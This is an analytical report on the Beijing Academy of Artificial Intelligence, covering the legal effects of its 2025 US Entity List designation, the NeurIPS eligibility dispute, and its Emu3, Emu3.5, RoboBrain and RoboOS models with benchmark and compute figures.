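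Supporters of the talks can also point out that such discussions had few other venues. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, argued just before Bletchley that meetings of this kind were a promising way to reduce large risks. Heide later ran the Safe AI Forum, so the argument came partly from a future organiser of such talks. Other channels existed, including long-running talks between a Tsinghua centre and American think tanks on AI and national security. But the Beijing dialogue was rare in letting leading AI scientists from both sides work out technical limits together and take them to Chinese officials the next day.

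The argument is weaker in 2026, because foreign scientists who want to discuss safety with Chinese colleagues no longer depend on a few private meetings, and depend even less on BAAI. Researchers from Fudan University and Huawei contributed to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which followed a scientific exchange in May. By September, Concordia AI was covering official talks on AI between China and the United States.

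### Foreign participation after March 2025

The US listing restricts exports to BAAI. It does not forbid meetings with BAAI staff, but it can make foreign institutions cautious. The Wire China argued that the listing would make international work on AI risks harder, and Singer and colleagues expected it to complicate contact with CnAISDA's members.

The Shanghai dialogue four months later fits that prediction, at least for BAAI. The Chinese partners were now two Shanghai institutes, and nobody signed for BAAI, which had been represented at all three earlier meetings. Zhipu, which the US had put on the same list in January 2025, had signatories in Beijing and Venice but none in Shanghai. Russell, Tegmark and Sam Bowman of Anthropic were among those who signed, so prominent researchers from American institutions were still willing to take part in a safety meeting in China.

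There are other possible reasons for BAAI's absence. A meeting in Shanghai would naturally have local partners, and participants changed from one dialogue to the next. Zeng Yi, who had signed the first three statements for organisations other than BAAI, did not sign in Shanghai either. The organisers have not explained the absence, so the listing is a likely but unproven reason.

Foreigners still attend the BAAI Conference, though the best-known guests have changed. In 2023 speakers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta. BAAI's announcement for 2026 promotes Diffie, Barto, Bo An of Singapore's Nanyang Technological University, and many Chinese founders and executives. It mentions Altman as a past speaker but lists no 2026 guest from an American AI company, whom BAAI would probably have advertised. The Entity List designation and growing rivalry between the companies may both have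 contributed to this. The companies had much less to lose by appearing in Beijing in 2023.

BAAI's attendance figures cannot settle the question because they do not separate foreign and Chinese participants. Chinese resentment of the restrictions is easier to document. After the World AI Conference in Shanghai in summer 2026, Alvin Wang Graylin wrote in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) that export controls and Entity List designations had become the main grievance, ahead of tariffs.

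## The US Entity List designation of March 2025

The US Commerce Department added BAAI to its Entity List on 25 March 2025, with immediate effect, and the rule appeared in the Federal Register on 28 March. Officials accused BAAI of developing AI models for defence but published no evidence. The listing blocks most legal purchases of American hardware and of foreign hardware made with American tools. It hardly affects published papers, public conferences or open-weight models, which account for most of BAAI's contact with other countries.

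### The charge, and the earlier one against Zhipu

A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, gave the committee's reasons for listing BAAI in two sentences of its rule, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). According to the committee, BAAI and the company Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology had acquired US items, and tried to acquire more, in support of China's military modernisation. Specifically, the committee said they had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips "for defense purposes".

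About ten weeks earlier, on 16 January, the Federal Register (2025) published a separate rule that listed Zhipu and nine related companies, but not BAAI. According to the rule, the companies furthered China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research.

The January charge is so broad that it could fit almost any company whose research the Chinese military might find useful, even one that had never bought an American chip or worked for the armed forces. The charge against BAAI includes both purchases and a military purpose, so it is more serious, and evidence could in principle confirm or refute it. But neither rule specifies a model, customer, purchase or date.

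| | Zhipu and related companies | BAAI and Wisdom Technology | Inspur and Sugon-linked firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 16 January 2025 | 25 March 2025 | 25 March 2025 |
| Main reason | AI research that advances military modernisation | US purchases for military modernisation; models and chips for defence | Work on supercomputers for military use, or on exascale machines |
| Licence applications | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial | Policy of denial |
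| Footnote 4 | No | Yes | Yes |

"Military modernization" is a stock phrase in these rules. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Imposed on 36 Entities*, a law firm's summary of an earlier round, shows that Commerce had applied it to most of a group that included many Chinese makers of AI chips. On the day it listed BAAI, Commerce also applied the phrase to 27 other Chinese organisations, adding that they had ties to activities such as the development of hypersonic weapons. The phrase alone therefore reveals little about BAAI, and the accusation depends on the words "for defense purposes".

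Commerce's press release describes the offence more loosely than the rule does. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025) announced 80 additions from several countries. It said the 12 organisations in the rule that listed BAAI had developed AI, supercomputers and chips for users in China "with close ties to the country's military-industrial complex". Unlike the rule, that description would cover supplying a language model to a shipyard that builds both warships and ferries, even if the shipyard used the model only to translate ferry manuals.

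### The company on the same floor

Commerce did not explain how Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology is connected to BAAI. The only link in the rule is their addresses. One of BAAI's two listed addresses is unit B201D-1 on the third floor of Building 8, No. 1 Zhongguancun East Road, and the company is in B201C-1 on the same floor. Judging by their numbers, the units appear to be next to each other and may once have been a single office.

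The company's name is another possible clue. "Wisdom Technology" may loosely translate a name that includes Zhiyuan, whose first character, 智, means wisdom or intelligence. But that character is common in the names of Chinese AI companies, including Zhipu.

Adjoining offices are better evidence of a connection than a shared building complex, because Zhipu's main company and three of its related companies also have addresses in the complex, in Building 9. The company with the office adjoining BAAI's may well be a BAAI subsidiary or close partner, but the rule does not identify its owners or its business.

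Commerce made the charge about chips against both organisations together, in wording that could be accurate even if one made only models and the other only chips. BAAI's published work on chips is software that lets models run on different makes of chip, and BAAI is not known to have designed a chip of its own. Wisdom Technology may design chips, or officials may know of work that BAAI has not published.

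### What a listing requires

A supplier needs a licence to provide BAAI with any item covered by the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on civilian and dual-use exports. These regulations cover goods in the United States, American goods anywhere in the world and some foreign-made goods. Even an ordinary office printer covered by the regulations requires a licence, though most Chinese buyers could import it without one.

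A supplier needs the licence whenever BAAI is the buyer, the recipient, an intermediary or the final user. Section 744.16 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations allows the usual licence exceptions for listed organisations only in a few special cases, such as aircraft safety in India and Pakistan.

Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a license application unless the applicant persuades them to approve it. The ten other firms in the rule that listed BAAI face a policy of denial, which is stricter. Six are subsidiaries of the server and cloud company Inspur. According to the committee, the other four worked on exascale supercomputers and supplied manufacturing capacity to Sugon, a computer maker that the US had listed in 2019.

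The committee adds an organisation to the list by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department can block a removal. To list an organisation, the committee needs only reasonable cause, based on "specific and articulable facts", to believe that it has acted against US interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. US law let Commerce issue the rule without notice or public comment, so BAAI had no formal chance to answer the charge beforehand.

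BAAI can ask the committee in writing to remove it, and the committee's decision is final within the department. Such requests sometimes succeed. In the January rule that listed Zhipu, the committee also removed three Indian nuclear organisations after a review, explaining that this would help energy cooperation between the United States and India. Diplomacy can therefore matter as well as an organisation's conduct.

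### How footnote 4 reaches foreign-made chips

The most far-reaching part of BAAI's entry is footnote 4, which extends US controls to many products made outside the United States, including ones with no American parts. The same footnote has applied to the speech-recognition company iFlytek since October 2022.

Under section 734.9(e)(2), a foreign-made product needs a US licence if it meets two conditions:

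1. The product comes directly from certain US technology or software for electronics, computing or telecommunications, or from a factory whose essential equipment does.
2. The supplier knows that BAAI is a party to the sale, or that the product will go into something BAAI makes, buys or orders.

Suppose a company in Taiwan makes a mid-range AI chip for a Chinese designer. The chip contains no American parts, but the factory uses American machines to etch the circuits, as nearly all advanced chip factories do. If the designer sells the chip to BAAI, the sale meets both conditions and needs a US licence, even though no American takes part.

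Zhipu's entries in the January rule do not have this footnote, so Zhipu could buy the same chip without a licence as long as its performance was below the limits that apply to all Chinese buyers. In this respect, the rule for BAAI, a small non-profit, is stricter than the January rule for Zhipu, one of China's leading AI companies.

As written, the footnote can apply even to a chip made in China if the factory uses the relevant American equipment. But the US government has few ways to detect or punish a sale between two Chinese organisations, so this part of the rule probably has more effect on suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea and other places that want to keep good relations with the United States.

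### Six practical cases

| What BAAI wants to do | US licence? | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Buy an Nvidia server | Yes | §§ 734.3(a), 744.11 |
| Buy a chip made in Taiwan | Yes, if it meets the footnote 4 conditions | § 734.9(e)(2) |
| Rent computing time from a cloud service | Usually no | §§ 734.13, 744.6 |
| Publish a paper with an American | No | § 734.7 |
| Download an open-weight model | No | § 734.7 |
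| Hold a joint workshop | No if it is public; sometimes if it is closed | §§ 734.7, 734.15 |

An Nvidia server shipped from the United States to BAAI needs a licence. So does one that a second-hand dealer in Shenzhen sells to BAAI, because the regulations cover transfers within a country as well as exports. The rule does not require BAAI to give up hardware it already owns, but replacement parts for an old server also need a licence, so its equipment may become harder to maintain.

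Cloud computing is a significant gap in the regulations because they control the movement of goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents time on a distant server does not receive the server. The eCFR's *Control Policy*, the government's online text of this part of the regulations as of July 2026, describes separate limits in section 744.6 on US persons' support for weapons of mass destruction and certain military-intelligence uses. An American cloud provider would therefore have to consider what BAAI was doing with the machines. If a provider bought servers specifically for BAAI, officials might also argue that BAAI was their real end user.

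Published research falls outside the regulations. Section 734.7 also excludes a manuscript that an author sends to co-authors, editors or reviewers with the aim of publishing it. An American can therefore write a public paper with a BAAI researcher and exchange drafts, but giving BAAI a private program or an unpublished chip design during the same project could require a licence.

The same section covers software that anyone can obtain freely, so BAAI can download an open-weight American model. A company that sent BAAI the private weights of an unreleased model could not rely on this exemption. The controls also do not stop Americans from downloading BAAI's own models, because the Entity List restricts only what people send to a listed organisation.

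How the export rules apply to a workshop depends on who can attend and what the participants share. Talks at a meeting open to the interested public count as published information. At a closed meeting, speakers can discuss policy or the general risks of AI without releasing controlled technology. But an engineer who showed BAAI staff unpublished details of a company's chip or model might need a licence, because section 734.15 treats showing or explaining technology as releasing it. Discussing red lines at a closed safety dialogue is therefore much easier legally than jointly testing an unreleased American model.

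### BAAI's reply

BAAI demanded that the United States reverse its decision. Chen reported in *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI cooperation* that BAAI called the listing a "mistake" and described itself as a non-governmental, non-profit institution whose results were open to the world. In its official statement, quoted in MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025), BAAI said the decision had no factual basis. It also said it had released about 200 models and, according to Cheng, nearly 100 datasets.

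These points answer only part of the charge. A non-profit can still work for an army, and "non-governmental" describes BAAI's legal form but not its origins in the city government. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of China's AI industry by a company that traces Chinese corporate records, groups BAAI's chairman and president with the heads of "state labs".

BAAI's better argument is that it releases its models openly. An army that pays for a secret advantage would not normally want the results published. BAAI's most popular models are small tools for searching text, which thousands of companies can use as easily as the Chinese military can. If the military downloaded one, BAAI would probably not know, and the download would not show that BAAI had developed it for defence.

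BAAI's open models support its claim to be an open institute, but they do not rule out the kind of work that the committee alleged. BAAI never released its largest Wudao model, and it could publish most of its work while still doing some projects in private.

BAAI's own account partly confirms one part of the charge, since BAAI used American technology, including the Nvidia chips that trained Aquila2. Using such chips was normal for a Chinese laboratory, and the rule does not indicate that BAAI bought any of them illegally. The disagreement is about BAAI's purpose, and the published rule gives only the committee's conclusion on that point.

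### Public evidence of military ties

BAAI is not known to have a contract with the Chinese military. This is weak evidence in its favour, because armed forces do not publish all their purchases and can commission research through an intermediary company or university. Neither the rule nor the press release cites a contract, a military customer or a paper that BAAI wrote with military researchers. The committee may have relied on classified information, which outsiders cannot assess.

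The most notable public link is the New Generation Sunway supercomputer, on which Tang Jie's team trained its largest Wudao models. In June 2019 Commerce had listed the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which developed the Sunway processors. The law firm Winston & Strawn wrote in *Five Chinese Entities Involved with Supercomputers Placed on Entity List* (2019) that Commerce considered the institute one of three organisations leading China's exascale programme, along with Sugon and the National University of Defense Technology. The firm noted that exascale computing is relevant to nuclear weapons, encryption and missile defence.

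BAAI's best-known project thus depended on a supercomputer from a programme that the US government already considered military. BAAI researchers also helped write the software used to train giant models on it. But scientists use national supercomputers for many civilian purposes, and the known Wudao demonstrations involved poems, captions and pictures. The link shows that BAAI worked close to organisations with military ties, but not that it built a model for the military. It also does not support the allegation about US purchases, because the Sunway's processors are Chinese.

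BAAI's early partner Megvii is a weaker case. WireScreen reports that Megvii is on US restriction lists for its surveillance work, which is a different accusation from developing military technology.

Joint papers are also difficult to interpret because the Pentagon's own list of foreign institutions it considers a danger to research it funds includes large civilian institutions as well as military academies. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* names Fudan University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a founding member of BAAI. These institutions employ many of China's computer scientists, so a BAAI paper with a co-author from one of them could as easily be about translation as about weapons.

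The Pentagon's list includes the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences, on which the city partly modelled BAAI, but not BAAI itself. USC's *Department of Defense (DoD) 1286 List* dates the latest additions to 23 July 2026, almost 16 months after Commerce listed BAAI. The omission slightly weakens the case against BAAI, because the Pentagon has a vote on the Entity List and describes the institutions on its own list as "confirmed" to be engaging in harmful activities. But the Pentagon's list has the narrower purpose of protecting research that the Pentagon pays for, and an institute with no role in such research might be missing for that reason alone.

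### Chip purchases since the listing

Goods already on their way to a port on 25 March 2025 under an existing order could still go to BAAI without a new licence if they left by 24 April. BAAI has not published a record of its hardware purchases since then, so the listing's effect on its computing power is unclear.

The listing probably made less difference to BAAI's supply of top-end chips than it would have a few years earlier. The United States has required a licence for exports of A100-class chips to any Chinese buyer since October 2022, and it extended the controls to the A800 in late 2023. By March 2025 BAAI could no longer freely buy either of the Nvidia chips it had used to train its largest Aquila2 model.

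The listing added controls on less powerful chips and everything used with them, including ordinary servers, network equipment and commercial software. If Washington relaxes its controls on China as a whole, an unlisted Chinese company could buy chips that a supplier still could not easily get permission to sell to BAAI.

BAAI began working on software for Chinese chips well before the listing, and the listing gave it another reason to continue. The range of chips the software supports does not show how many of them BAAI has been able to buy.

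When the United States added Zhipu to the Entity List, the company said that it already had all the core technology it needed and expected no substantial effect on its business, according to *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact* (Zhang, 2025). Zhipu had reason to reassure investors, but it later listed its shares in Hong Kong and installed tens of thousands of Chinese-made chips. A company on the Entity List can therefore still grow rapidly, at least if it can raise billions of dollars. BAAI has much less money, and footnote 4 also limits its choice of foreign suppliers.

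### Companies that BAAI partly owns

For a few weeks in 2025, the listing could also have restricted BAAI's subsidiaries and start-ups. On 29 September the Commerce Department issued a rule extending the controls to foreign companies in which listed organisations together own at least half, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). If BAAI owned 30 per cent of a start-up and Zhipu owned 20 per cent, the start-up would have faced the same restrictions even if it was not listed itself.

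Commerce suspended the rule on 10 November 2025 because of a trade truce between China and the United States. The suspension was due to end a year later, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. The suspension does not help Wisdom Technology because the committee listed it by name.

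If the rule returns, it could make BAAI a less attractive shareholder. A founder who hoped to buy foreign equipment would want BAAI and other listed investors to together hold less than half of the company. The rule would not necessarily affect the large companies that former Wudao researchers run, since none is known to be half-owned by BAAI.

### Foreign partners

After the listing, American companies continued to distribute BAAI's embedding models, which does not require sending BAAI anything. The models' high download figures in 2026 are further evidence that the listing did not cut BAAI off from foreign users.

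Joint research is more exposed to the restrictions because collaborators often exchange unpublished material. Universities may also discourage work that the law permits, since a mistake could be expensive or damage their reputation. The University of Rochester's *Engagement with Institutions on the "Entity List"* contains recommendations for faculty about working with some listed institutions and about journals affiliated with them. Such advice can lead a researcher to choose another partner even if nobody has forbidden the original project.

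The Pentagon's list affects research more directly than the Entity List does. From the 2026 fiscal year, the department is barred from funding fundamental research that involves collaboration with a listed institution. An American professor therefore cannot use Pentagon funding to work with Beijing's quantum institute. The ban does not apply to BAAI, although a university might still refuse to work with it because of the Entity List.

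BAAI's leaders do not face personal sanctions, according to WireScreen, so they can attend meetings and speak abroad if they can get visas and their hosts agree.

### The NeurIPS dispute

The clearest threat to BAAI's place in international research came from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which published new rules for submissions in March 2026. Its organisers said they could not provide peer review, editing or publishing to organisations under US sanctions, and linked to a government database. According to *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, the database included the Entity List. Read literally, the rules would have excluded papers from BAAI.

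China's largest federation of technology professionals responded with a boycott. Baptista of Reuters reported that NeurIPS reversed the policy on 27 March, within days of publishing it. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and admitted that the database covered far more restrictions than the conference had to follow.

The corrected policy, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only "Specially Designated Nationals", people and organisations on a separate sanctions list with much wider legal effects. Being on the Entity List does not make an organisation a Specially Designated National, so BAAI's listing alone no longer prevents its researchers from submitting papers. NeurIPS said its policy now matched those of ACM and IEEE, two large computing and engineering societies that publish many of the field's journals and conference papers. BAAI's listing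 should therefore not bar its researchers from publishing with them either.

The conference organisers had treated an export restriction as a ban on reviewing papers. They reversed course after Chinese researchers objected, well before the conference's opening in Sydney on 6 December 2026. A small institute objecting alone would have had much less influence than a national federation. The dispute shows that a listing can have effects that the regulations do not require.

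### The listing in late 2026

BAAI was apparently still on the Entity List in December 2026. The entries for Inspur's subsidiaries from the same rule were in force on 13 July, according to the eCFR. In August, WireScreen said its older map of restricted institutions had missed BAAI's addition to the list, and did not report a removal.

The truce of November 2025 brought some changes to the list. Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) reported that Commerce had removed one entity in China, but there is no sign that this was BAAI. BAAI publicly demanded its own removal in March 2025 but has not disclosed whether it also sent the committee a formal request.

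## Image, video and robot models, 2023–2026

BAAI has continued to train large models since the US listing, but its main models now work with pictures, video and robots. In *专访智源王仲远* (2026), BAAI's president, Wang Zhongyuan, told 界面新闻 that it no longer did any research on pure language models. He said it had finished exploring them two years earlier and handed the work to companies such as Zhipu, Moonshot and ModelBest.

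The best-documented results of this change are Emu3 and Emu3.5, which generate pictures and video, and RoboBrain, which plans the actions of robots. Emu3.5, released in October 2025, took more training compute than any other BAAI model whose compute can be estimated. But BAAI built both Emu3.5 and RoboBrain 2.0 on language models from Alibaba.

### How Emu3 turns pictures into tokens

Most image generators in 2024 used diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from pictures. To make a new picture, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps, guided by a description. Models that answered questions about pictures usually used a separate vision network to convert each picture into input for a language model. BAAI's first Emu model, from 2023, connected a language model to a diffusion model.

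A team led by Xinlong Wang tried to replace all of this with next-token prediction. CogView had generated pictures that way in 2021, and *Emu3* (2024) extended the method to video and to questions about pictures. As in CogView, a separate network, the tokenizer, converts pictures into tokens for the model to predict. Emu3's tokenizer turns a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,768. For video, it compresses four frames into the same number of tokens, 4,096. The training software adds the picture's size and marks the end of each row and frame. In some training examples the caption comes after the picture, which teaches the model to describe pictures.

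An ordinary colour picture of this size takes up about 6.3 million bits, at 24 bits per pixel. A vocabulary of 32,768 needs 15 bits per token, so the tokens take up about 61,000 bits, roughly a hundredth as much. Video still produces very long sequences. Five seconds at 24 frames a second is 120 frames, or 30 groups of four, which comes to 122,880 tokens. The team trained Emu3 on sequences of up to 131,072 tokens, just enough for such a clip.

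Visual tokens far outnumber the words in a caption, so the team gave them less weight in training:

loss = −Σ wᵢ × log p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens),

where *w* is 1 for a text token and 0.5 for a visual one. Without this correction, training would have improved the pictures at the expense of the text.

Emu3 has 8 billion parameters, and the team trained it from scratch. The training text came from the Aquila project, and the images came from the web, other image generators and BAAI's own collections. Most of the captions were generated by a version of the earlier Emu2 that the team had trained for captioning on about a million examples from OpenAI's GPT-4V. The team did not report the total number of training tokens, so there is no good way to estimate the compute.

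### Where Emu3 won and lost

The team's main claim was that Emu3 beat well-known specialised models: SDXL at making pictures, OpenSora 1.2 at making video and LLaVA-1.6 at answering questions about pictures.

| Test | Emu3 | Model it beat | Model that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval (short descriptions) | 0.66 | SDXL, 0.55 | Stable Diffusion 3, 0.74 |
| DPG-Bench (long descriptions) | 80.6 | SDXL, 74.7 | DALL-E 3, 83.5 |
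| VBench (video) | 81.0 | OpenSora 1.2, 79.8 | Gen-3, 82.3 |

Emu3's lead over SDXL on GenEval is partly due to the set-up. GPT-4V expanded the short descriptions for Emu3, which had trained mostly on long captions, but apparently not for SDXL. DPG-Bench is the fairer comparison because its descriptions are already long, and Emu3 scored higher than SDXL there too. In a test with 100 descriptions and three human judges for each, Emu3 beat SDXL and was level with DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 5.2. It did worse on FID, a statistical comparison with real photographs in which lower is better, scoring 12.8 against 9.9 for the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5.

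In video generation, Emu3 ranked below the commercial models Kling and Gen-3 and the open model CogVideoX, which has 5 billion parameters. Its clips had more movement than those of all 13 rivals, but it ranked last at showing people performing a requested action.

The claim about LLaVA-1.6 is weaker. It rests on an average over 12 tests, which works out at 62.1 for Emu3 and 61.7 for LLaVA-1.6. Emu3 scored lower on eight of the 15 tests in the full results. It was much better at reading charts and text (68.6 against 54.8 on ChartQA) and much worse on MMBench, a broad test of visual understanding (58.5 against 67.4). The two models were about equal overall, which is still a good result for Emu3 because it started without a ready-made language model or a separate vision network.

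The team trained Emu3 as a single model, then tuned one version to make pictures and video and another to answer questions. Its scores for the two kinds of task therefore come from different versions.

When BAAI launched the model in October 2024, Wang Zhongyuan said it had validated next-token prediction as a powerful approach beyond language, CGTN (2024) reported. The results partly support him, because a single method could match good specialised models of moderate size, but not the best ones. BAAI then set out to find out how much more training would help.

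### Emu3.5 and 790 years of video

| | Emu3 | Emu3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 34.1 billion |
| Starting point | Untrained | Alibaba's Qwen3 |
| Visual vocabulary | 32,768 | 131,072 |
| Tokens for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Longest training sequence | 131,072 tokens | 32,768 tokens |

More than half of the training data for *Emu3.5* (2025) came from 63 million internet videos, which averaged six and a half minutes and totaled about 790 years. The team's software kept one frame about every four seconds, transcribed the soundtrack using speech recognition, and put the frames and words in chronological order. The sequence from a cooking video might contain a picture of chopped onions, the words "now fry them until golden" and a picture of the pan. To predict the second picture well, the model must have learned something about what frying does to onions.

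BAAI calls Emu3.5 a world model, meaning one that predicts how a scene will change. The length of its training sequences limits how far ahead it can learn to predict. Each picture takes 1,024 tokens, so a sequence holds at most 32 pictures, which cover about two minutes at one picture every four seconds.

This time the team published enough to estimate the compute. Training took 700,000 steps and then another 240,000, each on 448 sequences of 32,768 tokens. That makes 10.3 trillion tokens in the first stage and 3.5 trillion in the second, so the training compute was about

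6 × 34.1 billion × 13.8 trillion ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 operations.

This is about nine times GPT-3's compute and more than four times that of Tele-FLM, the largest well-documented run among BAAI's language models. It is about a thirty-fifth of 10^26 operations. The figure excludes the later tuning, which was small by comparison, and all the compute Alibaba had used on Qwen3.

After the main training, the team tuned the model on 150 billion tokens of examples for particular tasks, such as editing pictures and illustrating instructions. It then used reinforcement learning, with automatic scorers rating how good the model's output looked, how well it matched the request, whether text in a picture was legible and whether a person's face stayed the same after an edit. The average rating rose from about 4.5 to 7.1 on a scale of 1 to 10.

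### A faster way to draw

Emu3.5 represents a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image as 4,096 tokens. Generating them one at a time took 512 seconds with simple software, or 120 seconds with BAAI's own FlagScale. Commercial rivals were much faster.

The team's solution was Discrete Diffusion Adaptation (DiDA). The model still writes text one token at a time, but when it reaches a picture, it fills all 4,096 positions with random tokens and improves them together over a series of steps. At each step, it can use the whole picture and all the earlier text and pictures. The team placed a noisy copy of each picture next to the clean one and trained the model to recover the original. The training needed only a few billion tokens, many of them generated by Emu3.5.

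DiDA cut the time to generate an image to 22 seconds with simple software and 10 seconds with FlagScale. The team advertises a twentyfold speedup, which matches the result with simple software. When FlagScale is used both with and without DiDA, the speedup is twelvefold.

The fast version of Emu3.5 lost little quality. Its score fell from 88.3 to 87.5 on DPG-Bench and from 7.59 to 7.56 on GEdit-Bench, a test of picture editing. But the team used the higher scores to compare Emu3.5 with its rivals. On GEdit-Bench, the fast version only tied with Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit, which also scored 7.56.

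Emu3.5 still learned by next-token prediction, but it used DiDA, a form of diffusion, to generate images faster. This qualifies the argument for Emu3, which was that next-token prediction made diffusion unnecessary. The team also added two optional diffusion decoders, one based on Stable Diffusion 3.5 for sharper pictures and one based on Alibaba's Wan2.2 to turn separate frames into continuous video. When pictures were rebuilt from their tokens, the sharper decoder reproduced small text correctly 19 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for the basic one.

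### Results against Google's image model

The team compared Emu3.5 mainly with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the Google model nicknamed Nano Banana. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Test | Emu3.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneIG, English (general image generation) | 0.564 | 0.550 | Qwen-Image, 0.539 |
| OneIG, Chinese | 0.529 | 0.337 | Qwen-Image, 0.548 |
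| LongText, English (long text in pictures) | 0.976 | 0.869 | GPT-Image-1, 0.956 |
| LongText, Chinese | 0.928 | 0.326 | Qwen-Image, 0.946 |
| ImgEdit (editing) | 4.41 | 4.28 | Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, 4.35 |
| GEdit-Bench (editing) | 7.59 | 7.10 | Qwen-Image-Edit, 7.56 |
| OmniContext (keeping a person or object the same) | 8.82 | 7.84 | GPT-4o, 8.80 |

Emu3.5 beat Google's model on every test in the table, by the widest margins in Chinese. Its lead over the best of the other models was usually small, and Alibaba's Qwen-Image beat it on both Chinese tests. Reinforcement learning may partly explain Emu3.5's strong text results, because one of the scorers used in training measured how accurately the model wrote words in a picture, which is much the same thing the text benchmarks measure.

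On ICE-Bench, a collection of 31 kinds of task, Emu3.5 scored slightly higher overall than Google's model (0.637 against 0.631). Google's model did better at swapping faces (0.595 against 0.528), drawing a given person and copying a given style. On GEdit-Bench, its pictures also looked better (7.96 against 7.70), although Emu3.5 followed the instructions more closely.

The team made its boldest claims about tasks that combine pictures and text over several steps. On illustrated stories, with ChatGPT as the judge, Emu3.5 won 49 per cent of comparisons with Google's model and lost 41 per cent. For illustrated instructions the figures were 52 and 39 per cent. The gap was wider for exploring an imaginary place (66 to 35) and for showing the stages of a robot's task (67 to 31).

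These four comparisons are much weaker evidence than the benchmarks. BAAI designed them and had tuned Emu3.5 on all four tasks. Some of the test scenes for exploration and robots came from the same collections as its training data. Google's model was a general image generator that nobody had prepared specifically for these tests. The team wrote that such abilities were "still under-evaluated" and called for better benchmarks and human judges. It also gave no scores for answering questions about pictures, which was half of what BAAI had built Emu3 to do.

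### Outside use and the missing chip names

BAAI made all of these comparisons itself, but outsiders can check them because it released the weights and code. BAAI's *Emu3.5* project page also offers web and mobile apps and support for vLLM. Repeating the training would be harder, because it would take a large cluster and the data included private collections and videos that BAAI had obtained through partners.

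BAAI's download figures don't show how many people use Emu3.5. 沈 reported in June 2026 that all of BAAI's open models together had passed 1 billion downloads, but the BGE models probably account for most of those.

The team did not name the chips that trained Emu3.5, and its use of FlagScale does not identify them because that software runs on chips from many manufacturers. BAAI almost certainly began the training run under the new restrictions, because Emu3.5 builds on Qwen3, which Alibaba released at the end of April 2025, a month after the US listing.

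BAAI could have trained its largest known model on machines it had owned for years, if enough of them could work together, so the training does not show that it had found a new supply of chips. The Jiuding platform could have done the main training in 82 days at 40 per cent of its 2022 capacity, or in a little over four months at 25 per cent. Either would fit between April and the release in October.

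### RoboBrain as a planner for robots

RoboBrain plans a robot's actions but does not control its motors. BAAI developed the first version with Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Hong Kong. *RoboBrain* (Ji, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes three abilities. To have a robot pour tea, the model would divide the job into steps, mark the part of the teapot to hold, and draw the path that the robot's hand should follow.

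BAAI's RoboBrain 2.0, from July 2025, comes in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. According to the *RoboBrain 2.0 Technical Report* (2025), the model accepts instructions, pictures from several cameras, video, and a structured list of the objects and robots in a building. It can answer with a plan in words or with positions in a picture, such as a point, a box or a path. Other software turns these answers into movement.

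The team started from Qwen2.5-VL, an Alibaba model that could already process pictures and text, and trained it in three stages. The first used 4.8 million examples of general questions, locations and plans. The second used 224,000 examples closer to a robot's work, including video from the robot's point of view. The third trained the model to reason step by step, first on 195,000 examples with reasoning written by GPT-4o, then through reinforcement learning on 45,000 questions whose answers a program could check.

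The first two stages ran on 128 GPUs for the small model and 512 for the large one, and the third used only 32. The team did not name the make of these GPUs either. These clusters are modest, and BAAI had used 512 A100s for Aquila2-34B in 2023.

The team tested RoboBrain 2.0 on more than 12 public benchmarks and reported the best results on six. Those six included RefSpatial-Bench, in which a model has to point to the place a complicated description refers to, and EgoPlan2, in which it chooses the next step of a task from video. Some of the tests closely resembled the training data. For example, the team had produced 802,000 training examples with the method behind RefSpatial, and 44,000 planning examples for groups of robots, another area in which it reported the best results.

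The lead on RefSpatial-Bench may have lasted only a year. In July 2026, *RynnBrain 1.1* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from Alibaba's research academy, reported that its largest model beat every other model evaluated on that test and two others. The model has 122 billion parameters but uses about 10 billion for each token, so it may need less computation per token than the 32-billion-parameter RoboBrain. Alibaba, which had supplied RoboBrain's starting point, was therefore also competing with it directly.

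### RoboOS and trials on physical robots

BAAI wrote RoboOS to connect RoboBrain to robots. In *RoboOS*, Tan, Hao and colleagues (2025) compare its structure to the brain and the cerebellum, which coordinates movement. RoboBrain runs on a central server and does the planning. Each robot has its own library of skills, such as grasping or navigating to a table, and all the robots share a memory of where things are, what has happened and how much battery each robot has left.

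In one demonstration, a user asked for an apple and a knife. RoboOS looked up the objects and the available robots, and RoboBrain divided the request into tasks for a humanoid robot, a two-armed robot and a single-armed one. Independent tasks ran at the same time, and the rest ran in sequence. A separate program supervised each task and could change the plan. For example, if a robot cannot find an egg on the kitchen counter, this program can check the shared memory and send the robot to the fridge.

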